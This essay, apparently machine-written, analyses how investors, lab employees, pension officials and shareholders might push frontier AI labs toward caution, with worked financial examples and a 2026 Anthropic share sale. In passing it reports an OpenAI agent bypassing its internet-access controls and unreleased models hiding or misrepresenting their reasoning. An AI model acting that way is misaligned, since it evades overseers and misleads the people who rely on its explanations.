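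### What investors did at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mollman (2023) reported that by Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were working to bring him back. According to Beltran (2023), the venture firms wanted to save their investment because OpenAI might become worthless if Altman moved to Microsoft. Some considered suing the board.

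The investors couldn't give the board orders, because it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and no investor had a seat on it. The weekend's talks stalled over Altman's role and the board's membership, according to *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023). But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power as well as its money. Some investors hoped to use Microsoft's cloud credits and the employees' anger as leverage, according to a Forbes report cited in Maginative's *Investors Push to Reinstate Altman as Backlash Intensifies Against OpenAI Board*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Microsoft then said it was hiring Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and others. Within days Altman was back at OpenAI, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

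Brookings credits the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and a lab can't easily replace people with such rare skills. But the investors had made the threat more believable. Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and Thrive had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed. We can't tell from this one case whether the investors would have won if the staff had sided with the board.

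The episode supports the claim that funders have influence, but these funders used it to protect their investment. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, the directors distrusted Altman partly because he told them a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. The investors therefore helped overrule a board that was trying to hold the chief executive to account. An investor who wanted to slow a lab down would have a harder task, because she would probably be opposing the chief executive and asking her fellow investors to risk their returns.

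### A pledge by venture firms

Three days before OpenAI's board acted, a group of venture firms promised to encourage responsible AI. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, had announced the plan that October, according to *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023). A non-profit he founded, Responsible Innovation Labs, wrote the commitments with advice from the US Department of Commerce. Axios (2023) counted 35 investors who signed, and PYMNTS counted more than 40.

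The signatories agreed to encourage five practices at the start-ups they back. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarises these as setting up internal oversight of AI, being open about how it is built, forecasting its risks and benefits, testing that products are safe, and continuing to improve. Government Technology called them "broad-strokes principles". A company that makes a customer-service chatbot could follow all five, and so could a frontier lab that tested a dangerous model, published the results and released it anyway. The practices did not include a level of danger at which a fund should refuse to invest.

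Other venture investors opposed this kind of caution. Adekoya quotes Marc Andreessen calling AI safety regulation a "negative, risk-aversion frame", and notes that his firm helped found Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes restrictive AI laws. The firm argues that many small companies working in the open can develop safeguards together, and that strict rules could stifle them. This may be true of ordinary faults, which users can find and report, but it is less convincing for a danger that could do irreversible harm the first time it appears.

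A month after the pledge, the human-rights group Amnesty International accused venture firms that fund generative AI of neglecting their responsibilities, in *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023). Two years later, Adekoya found that few venture firms had a public AI safety policy. But Adekoya looked closely at only four firms and often had to infer their views from blog posts and press releases, so the review can't show whether the signatories kept their promises.

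Other groups have since taken up the idea. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes guidance for venture funds and their limited partners. The groups writing the guidance consulted investors at a Stanford meeting whose participants represented more than $4 trillion. Limited partners could do more than a pledge because they can refuse to invest in a manager's next fund.

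A firm can sign a pledge without giving up much. Turning down a deal because of the danger would be much better evidence that a fund was willing to act on the risk. But funds had more and more to lose by turning down AI deals. About 60% of Sequoia's new deals in 2023 were in AI, up from 16% the year before.

### If other investors supply the money

Suppose an investor withholds $1 billion from a lab because it won't accept her safety conditions, and other investors supply 80% of the sum. (These figures and the others in this example are invented.) The lab ends up with $200 million less than it wanted. In general,

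shortfall = money withheld × (1 − share replaced)

If the lab spends $10 billion a year, $200 million pays for about a week.

The share of her money that other investors would replace also limits what she can demand. Suppose every dollar the lab fails to raise costs its owners a dollar of profit. To keep her, they would accept a safety measure that costs them $150 million but not one that costs $300 million, because losing her money would cost them less. If others would replace only 20% of her money, the owners would accept a measure costing up to $800 million.

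Investors can put more pressure on a lab by acting together. Suppose five of them each plan to invest $1 billion, and outside investors have only $800 million to spare. If one of the five refuses, the outside investors replace 80% of her money. If all five refuse, the same $800 million replaces only 16% of theirs, and the lab is $4.2 billion short.

If other investors would replace most of the money an investor withholds, her threat to leave is weaker, but the case for investing is stronger. She can't claim both that her refusal would badly hurt a lab and that her money hardly helps it. If the first investor puts in her $1 billion after all, the lab has only $200 million more than it would have had without her. The other $800 million replaces money from people who may care less about safety. Tallinn had this in mind when he said "I want to displace money that doesn’t care", as quoted in Semafor's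 *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

Nobody has measured what share of a withheld investment in a frontier lab other investors would replace. The share was probably very high for Anthropic by November 2026, when investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. It is harder to judge for 2021, when Tallinn led the company's first large funding round. His friends and colleagues say he believes a less safety-minded investor might otherwise have taken his place, according to ERR News, citing the *WSJ*. Even if he is right, another investor's money might not have been a perfect substitute, because backing from somebody known for worrying about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit researchers who shared his worries.

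### What Tallinn's investments achieved

Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind in 2011. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he took part in discussions that led Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of the sale. He says the arrangement "ultimately failed". After a sale, the sellers have no shares left to withhold if the buyer breaks its promise.

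He led a funding round that raised $124 million for Anthropic. He had mixed feelings about it, because the company cared about safety but would also add a competitor to the race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser rather than taking one himself. Muehlhauser had run a research institute devoted to the dangers of AI, and he served on Anthropic's board in its early years.

By the spring of 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking labs to pause for six months, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful lab, and said it had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns, but he doubted that anyone should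 be building such systems. Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* reports that in December 2026 he told the BBC he expected human extinction within a few years if governments did nothing, and that he called for a worldwide halt to training new models.

Despite his disappointment, Tallinn may have made a difference, since nobody knows how Anthropic would have behaved with other backers. But his experience suggests that a sympathetic founder and a worried investor are not enough. He had access, money and a director he trusted, and he still didn't get the pause he wanted most.

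Jaan Tallinn's investment may do more good through the donations it funds. He has donated about $170 million to AI safety, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. The size of his stake in Anthropic isn't public, but NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites reports that it could earn him tens of billions of dollars. Giving away $10 billion of that would be almost 60 times what he has donated so far. However, he could not easily sell the stake until Anthropic had become one of the world's most valuable companies, and he forecasts that there may be only a few years left to spend the money.

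He has also tried donating money instead of investing it. In 2020 he gave cryptocurrency to Faculty AI, a London company he had already backed, for a programme on present-day problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy, according to Fortune (2020). Donors can specify how their money is used, which shareholders can seldom do. But the company might then spend less of its own money on the same work.

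Another approach is to fund only companies that work on safety. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up school Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 and planned to invest about $100,000 at a time. Venture funds typically take around ten years to show their returns, so it is too early to judge this one. Its investments are also tiny beside the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had fired Altman, co-founded that company to build superintelligence safely. Large investors will evidently fund a company that presents itself as focused on safety, but this one is also trying to build a very powerful technology and would add to the danger if its safety methods failed.

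### What to ask for, and when

A private investor can ask for much more than a promise to be responsible.

| Term | What it allows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on budgets and on who runs the company | The other directors can outvote her |
| Right to information | Early sight of test results and accidents | She may have no power to act on them |
| Veto | Blocking a named decision, such as weakening the safety policy | Founders with other offers will refuse it |
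| Payment in stages | Holding back money until outside evaluators approve the safeguards | Holding it back lowers the value of the shares she already has |
| Condition on a sale | Making a buyer promise to keep safeguards | The buyer may break the promise later |

Adekoya proposes something close to payment in stages, which is difficult to enforce. Suppose an investor agrees to pay a lab $1 billion in four equal parts, each after the lab passes an outside review. The lab passes the first three reviews but fails the fourth. If she withholds the last $250 million, the lab may have to delay its next model, which could cut the value of her $750 million stake by a third, a loss of $250 million. The lab wants the money too, so both sides have a reason to waive the review. The condition would be stronger if somebody with no money in the lab, such as an independent trust, also had to agree to any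 change.

Investors have the most power before they hand over the money, usually when a company is young. In 2021, $124 million bought between a fifth and just over a quarter of Anthropic, which was then worth around $461 million. At the sale price in November 2026, the same sum would have bought less than 0.01%. The investor who leads an early round also negotiates the terms that the others accept. But at that stage neither side knows which dangers the technology will bring, so precise conditions are hard to write. One solution is to agree early on who will decide, for example by giving an independent body the right to stop a release, and to leave the technical tests for later.

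A later investor can still have influence if the lab depends on something only that investor can supply. Microsoft's cloud credits gave it leverage over OpenAI in 2023 that an ordinary shareholder would not have had. Chipmakers and cloud companies could use the same leverage to demand safeguards, though they would lose sales if the safeguards slowed the lab down.

### Appeals from inside the labs

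Employees can put pressure on a lab by threatening to quit or to voice their concerns publicly, even though they have no capital to withhold. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped get their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave. By 2026 many people at the leading labs wanted more caution, so an investor who also wanted it could have found allies among them.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research across the industry. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that the letter requested preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The letter also left out the full extent of the dangers, so people could sign it without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

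OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this committed them to very little because its request was to the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for compulsory tests of whether people could lose control of advanced AI, so the letter did not convert him. It did provide a count of worried employees, which made it harder to dismiss them as a few eccentrics.

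Jacob Coxon's resignation six weeks later reached far more people. Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. They contained little that was new to his colleagues. The Irish Times quoted one Anthropic employee who wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Hubinger's estimate followed within a day, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon gave their own warnings. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Once a few had spoken, others could speak more safely.

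Roy Bahat, who heads the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, published in Fortune's newsletter for dealmakers, that the message was old and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. The fear doesn't seem to have spread far through finance, since fund managers still named an AI bubble as the biggest threat two months later.

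A resignation uses up an employee's leverage and leaves one fewer worried person in the lab. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helped launch the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week. She encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage, and the group wants to help them work together to hold companies to their safety commitments. A joint threat to leave, like the one in 2023, would be much harder for a lab to ignore than one person's departure. But such a threat would become less effective each year if AI systems take over more of the research.

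### What executives said and what they changed

Altman and Amodei replied quickly. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and hoped such slowdowns would become normal until the industry had accepted safety standards. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier the same week. Both mostly described what they would do if others did the same. The Irish Times also reported obstacles to slowing down, including competition law, Chinese rivals and the companies' plans to sell shares.

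The table lists what the two labs changed.

| Change | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI put Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, on its non-profit board in September | The appointment came in the week Coxon resigned, so OpenAI may have planned it beforehand |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | One of its agents had bypassed controls on internet access |
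| Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, the testing group, assess its models and safety practices | It may have wanted to reassure investors or head off stricter rules |
| Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to build their successors | It needed time to protect its models from theft |

Christiano's appointment as a director gave a vote to a critic of the AI industry. He said he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But like Muehlhauser at Anthropic, he was one of several directors.

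By the end of November, METR, an outside body, had already published an assessment that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This finding bears directly on the danger Coxon and Hubinger had described.

The training delay is the best candidate for a change caused by persuasion, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He also said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry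 legal risk. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay. It must have made the decision either before Coxon resigned or within about seven weeks afterwards. The staff may have persuaded their executives, but the timing fits equally well if the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the executives directly, or if they wanted to look careful before selling shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes experts who suspected both companies of seeking public favour and trying to shape the rules that would govern them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

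The effects of incidents and persuasion are hard to separate because the incidents also made people more persuasive. Coxon said the Hugging Face attack had added to his concerns before he left. He also thought such warning shots "have made pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In 2023, Tallinn's institute had asked for a pause with famous signatories but no comparable incident, and the labs did not pause.

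On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that employees thought their executives had become "out of touch" with the danger. Neither company agreed to stop training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

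Executives seem to expect events to change minds more than argument does. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives were privately preparing in October for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They believed no regulation could pass yet and wanted to shape the rules politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it regarded none of them as inevitable. If the danger is abrupt, though, the first event large enough to change politicians' minds may also be too large to recover from.

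## Pension officials, shareholders and public campaigns

A big pension fund owns a slice of nearly every company that an AI disaster would damage. This gives it a financial reason to worry about such disasters, one that most venture investors lack. Economists call an investor with such broad holdings a universal owner.

### What a universal owner stands to lose

Suppose a frontier lab could release a model early by skipping some safety tests. In this example, which uses invented figures, the early release would raise the lab's expected value by $150 billion, even after accounting for the chance that it ruins the lab. It would also add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that cuts the value of other companies by $20 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion.

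| | Owns 0.1% of the lab and nothing else | Owns 0.1% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the lab | $150 million | $150 million |
| Expected loss on other companies | none | $200 million |
| Result | $150 million better off | $50 million worse off |

The two investors own the same amount of the lab but want opposite things from it. The universal owner should oppose the early release whenever

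added chance of disaster × loss to other companies > gain to the lab

In this example, that means whenever the release adds more than three-quarters of a percentage point to the risk. A campaign against the release that costs the fund $1 million is worth running if it has better than a one-in-fifty chance of success.

Universal ownership makes an investor bear part of the externality. The rest remains external because the fund counts deaths only to the extent that they lower the profits of companies in its portfolio. Universal ownership also weakens the argument that an investor can ignore extinction, which assumed that her choices don't affect the odds. An owner large enough to influence a lab would have a reason to do so, because extinction would destroy everything it holds.

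Pension officials had used this kind of reasoning about other risks. Seventeen officials, most of them state treasurers, wrote to Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, that pension funds "bear the consequences of unmanaged risks", and gave climate change, corporate governance and supply chains as examples (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers*). They noted that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the American stock market by value, so a large fund can hardly avoid owning them. An investor who can't sell a company's shares has to press the company to change.

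### Funds that buy automatically

Many pension funds hold shares across the market through index funds. New York City's pension funds had $330 billion at the end of August 2026 and pay for the retirement of more than 750,000 people. Before Anthropic's listing, only about $7 million of that was exposed to the company, through private equity funds. A spokesperson for the city's comptroller told AFP that the city would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined an index, as Daily Sabah reported. The indexes the city follows include the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the whole American market.

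Republican officials have made a similar complaint about OpenAI. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when it goes public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers". They were concerned about Sam Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, not AI disasters.

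Even before the sale, index funds owned part of Anthropic indirectly, through their shares in Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. After the offering, Amazon was due to hold about 14.7% of the company and Alphabet about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares on sale were about 6% of the company, so an index fund that owns the same fraction of every company would have over four times as much of Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet as through the offering. Stopping the sale would not have kept the city's pensioners out of Anthropic or protected them from a disaster that hit the rest of their portfolio.

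An index fund's manager has much less reason to act than the people whose money it manages. Suppose a manager's funds own 10% of every company, and a year of pressure on the labs would prevent an expected $10 billion of losses across the market. The manager's savers would gain $1 billion. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, its own income would rise by $500,000, which wouldn't pay for much pressure. The other $9 billion would go to investors who use other managers and contributed nothing. (These figures are invented too.)

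Managers also face political pressure from both sides. Cohen and colleagues were replying to Republican officials who had written to the same managers a few weeks earlier. In the Utah State Treasurer's *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty* (2025), the officials said that managers' engagement with companies "should be minimal to begin with", and asked for detailed evidence that it met traditional standards. BlackRock answered both groups in a single letter. A manager that pressed AI labs to slow down might lose one group as clients, even if the other approved.

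So the investors who would lose most from a market-wide disaster are mostly represented by managers who have little to gain by preventing it. Pension officials can bypass these managers by contacting companies directly, and in 2026 several did.

### From SpaceX to Anthropic

The first big listing of the year gave officials a chance to object to how much control founders keep. In May Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to SpaceX with New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund. Together they managed more than $1 trillion. The NYC Comptroller (2026) said SpaceX's reported plans would favour managers more than those of any other company of its size ever listed in America. In June thirteen state officials joined another appeal, organised by the Council of Institutional Investors, over the company's unequal voting rights and the independence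 of its board (Maryland Comptroller, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*, 2026). SpaceX went public that month.

These were ordinary complaints about shareholders' rights. Levine's letter to Dario Amodei, which became public on 15 October, went further and asked Anthropic to pause its offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Levine used the company's own statements to support his request. A month earlier Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and the press had reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus mentioned existential risk. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) quotes Levine's conclusion that anyone so worried should be cautious about the timing of a share sale as well as the pace of research.

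The argument about consistency is good, but pausing the sale would not have paused development, because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and could have kept training models without the offering. A delay would have kept about $80 billion from the company, which might eventually have slowed its work. It would also have postponed the public prospectus, which contained more about Anthropic's safety problems than many investors had seen before. Levine could have asked for something that affected the danger more directly, such as a commitment to delay particular models.

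Anthropic didn't immediately reply to reporters. Eleven days later it filed its prospectus publicly, and it sold the shares on 18 November. Levine had very little to bargain with because the city's indirect stake was tiny and other investors were ready to buy anything it declined.

In November six state financial officers who had signed the 2025 letter to BlackRock asked for an analysis of how a delay of 6, 12 or 24 months would affect Anthropic's cash, given that the company must keep paying for computing power. This question is easier to answer than whether AI is safe, and it concerns the kind of loss that pension trustees are plainly allowed to consider.

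SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds and campaigns mostly on labour rights, first urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering. Writing to a bank makes some sense, because buyers can sue the banks as well as the company if a prospectus is misleading. But that liability gives a bank a reason to check what Anthropic disclosed, not to judge whether the company should build the technology. On 10 November SOC wrote to prospective investors and urged caution. The sale went ahead eight days later.

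### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the day Anthropic set its IPO price, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement signed by at least 80 researchers, executives and academics. The signatories' main complaint was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the centre alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

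The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow. The group held differing views on AI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, beside people who want it to slow down. This range of opinion makes the accusation harder to dismiss as the view of one faction. It may also explain why the signatories asked the public only to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", since they were unlikely to agree on what the company should do. Not every signatory was neutral, since Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

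Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". He also said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while telling prospective investors in private that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. But Anthropic's prospectus had already publicly described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

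Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the statement, but we can infer little from that, because rules restrict what it may say during an offering. It cited those rules in October when it declined to comment to a Los Angeles Times columnist who had asked about the prospectus. Amodei had answered similar criticism that month from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI rules. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, filtering biology requests very strictly and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Thezvi accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced some of them on the company.

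The list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but it doesn't address the signatories' charge about self-improvement, which the company still pursues even though Amodei himself considers it dangerous.

The statement's timing limited what its signatories could achieve. Investors had already placed their orders when it appeared, and the shares began trading the next day. A campaign called "Block the IPO" opposed the sale altogether, and protesters went to Nasdaq, where the shares were to trade, but they didn't stop the sale either.

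The lawsuit Moran reported, in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building dangerous models, may have more effect in the long run than a petition, because a judge can make a company hand over documents and pay damages. But courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury, which is hard when they sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The suit was still unresolved when the shares began trading.

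### A campaign with the law behind it

Campaigners had done better against OpenAI in 2025, when it planned to separate its business from the non-profit that controlled it. Philanthropies, non-profits and labour groups asked California's attorney general to make sure the new company followed the state's charity law. That May, OpenAI gave way and announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Executives said privately that this was necessary to reduce the opposition, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Executives Rattled by Campaigns to Derail For-Profit Restructuring*.

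Officials in that case, unlike Levine, could refuse something OpenAI needed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are responsible for protecting their states' charities and could sue OpenAI or demand a settlement before it reorganised. About $19 billion of funding depended on the reorganisation, so a delay would have been expensive. OpenAI considered leaving California. The campaigners won only part of what they wanted, since OpenAI reorganised that October and dropped the limits on its investors' profits.

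No official could do this to Anthropic's sale on safety grounds. Securities regulators judge what a company discloses, and New York City's comptroller could only decline to buy.

### How far votes can reach

Once a company is listed, its shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. They might ask for a report on AI risk or a board committee to oversee it. Most such proposals are not binding, so directors can ignore them even if they pass, but a large vote in favor embarrasses the directors and can reduce their support when they stand for re-election.

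The percentages can mislead when a founder controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the shares and casts about 61% of the votes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). All ten shareholder proposals there failed in May 2026. Suppose 60% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg support a proposal and he opposes it. The reported result is

60% × 39% ≈ 23%

Most of the independent votes favoured the proposal, but it seems to have lost badly. At Microsoft or Amazon, where nobody controls a majority of the votes, 23% support would mean that nearly four-fifths of the votes went against it. Alphabet is more like Meta because its two founders together hold a majority of the votes. An AI proposal could therefore do better at Amazon than at Meta even if independent shareholders at both companies cared about it equally.

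Public shareholders have little hope of winning a vote at Anthropic that the founders oppose. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the equity, but a company they control holds a special share with 50.1% of the stockholder vote, enough to win even if every other vote went against them. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that percentage. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition ends, or if a large majority of the founders give it up.

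A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, owns no equity but elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. After the founders' share has gone, shareholders can take those seats back only with the votes of 85% of the ordinary voting shares, so anyone with a little over 15% can stop them. However, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

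Shareholders have one other tool, a lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of a listed benefit corporation's shares sue its directors for failing to balance profit against other people's interests. New York City's funds will easily pass that threshold if they buy the company through an index. But the directors have broad discretion over how to balance these interests. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway even in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

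### The case for founder control

Anthropic defends its structure as a way to protect its mission from financial pressure. A hedge fund that wanted it to release a model before safety tests were finished, for example, couldn't replace the board. The company's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this might work. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, the founders could continue the dispute without fearing a shareholder revolt. A California judge called the government's action unlawful retaliation in August, but an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September.

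Investors' behaviour supports this defence. Technology shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slowdown, so ordinary shareholders might well vote for faster development if they controlled Anthropic. Universal owners might vote the other way, but only if their managers took the trouble to work out that a disaster would cost them more than the lab could earn.

However, the same votes also protect the founders from people who want more caution. Even if Levine and every other pension official in America supported a safety proposal, the founders could still reject it. The structure helps if the founders are more careful than the average shareholder and stay that way when caution becomes expensive, but investors have no way to enforce this.

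Anthropic's trust is supposed to help, but a company's owners can overrule overseers who hold no shares. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the following year and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects most of the board, but its trustees would still have to be willing to confront the founders.

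Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called Anthropic's governance design "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on shares that give buyers so little say in the company. A discount would make control more expensive for the founders and compensate buyers for their weak rights, but it would not make anyone outside the company safer.

### What a delay would do to the cash

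The six state officers' question matters because a lab can't keep a promise to wait if it can't afford the delay. Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing power, much of it even if it has nothing to run. The New Republic cites $475 billion over the next decade, mostly in contracts that the company can't cancel. The Business Times puts Anthropic's commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year and some payments running to 2045. In one set of deals, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which it expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

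Suppose a lab has $100 billion in cash. It pays $8 billion a month for computing and $2 billion a month for everything else, and its current models bring in $6 billion. A new model would raise revenue to $12 billion, enough to make a profit, but the lab delays it for safety. (All the figures are invented.) Its cash at the end of the delay is

starting cash − months of delay × (computing + other costs − revenue)

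With these figures, each month of waiting costs $4 billion. The real cost could be higher if customers leave for a rival's newer model, or lower if the suppliers let the lab postpone payments or resell the computing power. The table gives the cash left, in billions of dollars. In the last two columns, revenue falls by $100 million a month after the first month.

| Delay | All computing bills fixed, revenue steady | All computing bills fixed, revenue falling | Half the computing bills postponed, revenue falling |
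|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 76 | 75 | 99 |
| 12 months | 52 | 45 | 93 |
| 24 months | 4 | −24 | 72 |

The lab can afford a year's delay in every case. A two-year delay would bankrupt it if its customers gradually left and its suppliers insisted on full payment. But if it could postpone half of its bills, it would still have most of its cash after two years. For a lab that wants the option to slow down, the right to postpone payments may therefore be worth more than a large reserve. A fixed contract works against a promise to pause because it makes each month of delay more expensive.

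Labs would probably also lose less revenue if they all delayed together, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. A lab that would go bankrupt if it waited alone could survive a coordinated delay.

Anthropic is richer than the lab in the example. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments before the sale and more than $200 billion after it. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.4 billion. If those costs doubled and its revenue stopped growing, it would lose about $18 billion a quarter, and its cash would last nearly three years.

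This rough calculation treats accounting costs as cash payments. Anthropic's computing costs rose 78% in that quarter, so they could more than double, and revenue might fall. Even so, the commitments don't seem large enough to rule out a delay of 6 or 12 months. If Anthropic won't accept one, the more likely reasons are that it would lose customers to rivals and disappoint its new shareholders. A two-year delay would be much riskier, because well over $800 billion of its commitments fall due after the first year.

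Pension funds might have more influence as lenders than as shareholders. The Business Times observes that a lender can negotiate reporting duties and veto rights, while someone who buys Anthropic's ordinary shares gets only a warning. But lenders want to be repaid, so most would use those rights to protect the lab's revenue. A fund that wanted to help a lab afford caution would have to offer terms that ease the pressure for revenue, such as pausing loan repayments while the lab delays a model for safety.

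### The comparison with climate change

Like an AI catastrophe, climate change harms a pension fund's whole portfolio, and funds have spent years pressing companies about it. New York City's funds went further than most. In April 2025 Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, announced that three of them had told the managers of their listed investments to submit plans for pushing companies to cut emissions. If a manager refused or its plan was too weak, Lander's office would recommend offering its contract to other firms. The threat gave index managers a commercial reason to act, which they otherwise lack.

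From 2019 to 2024, the weighted average emissions of the companies in the funds' share and corporate bond portfolios fell by 37%, according to Mondaq's *New York City Pension Funds Double Down On Decarbonization*. The figure covers emissions from the companies' own operations and from the energy they buy. The drop beat the funds' targets for 2025.

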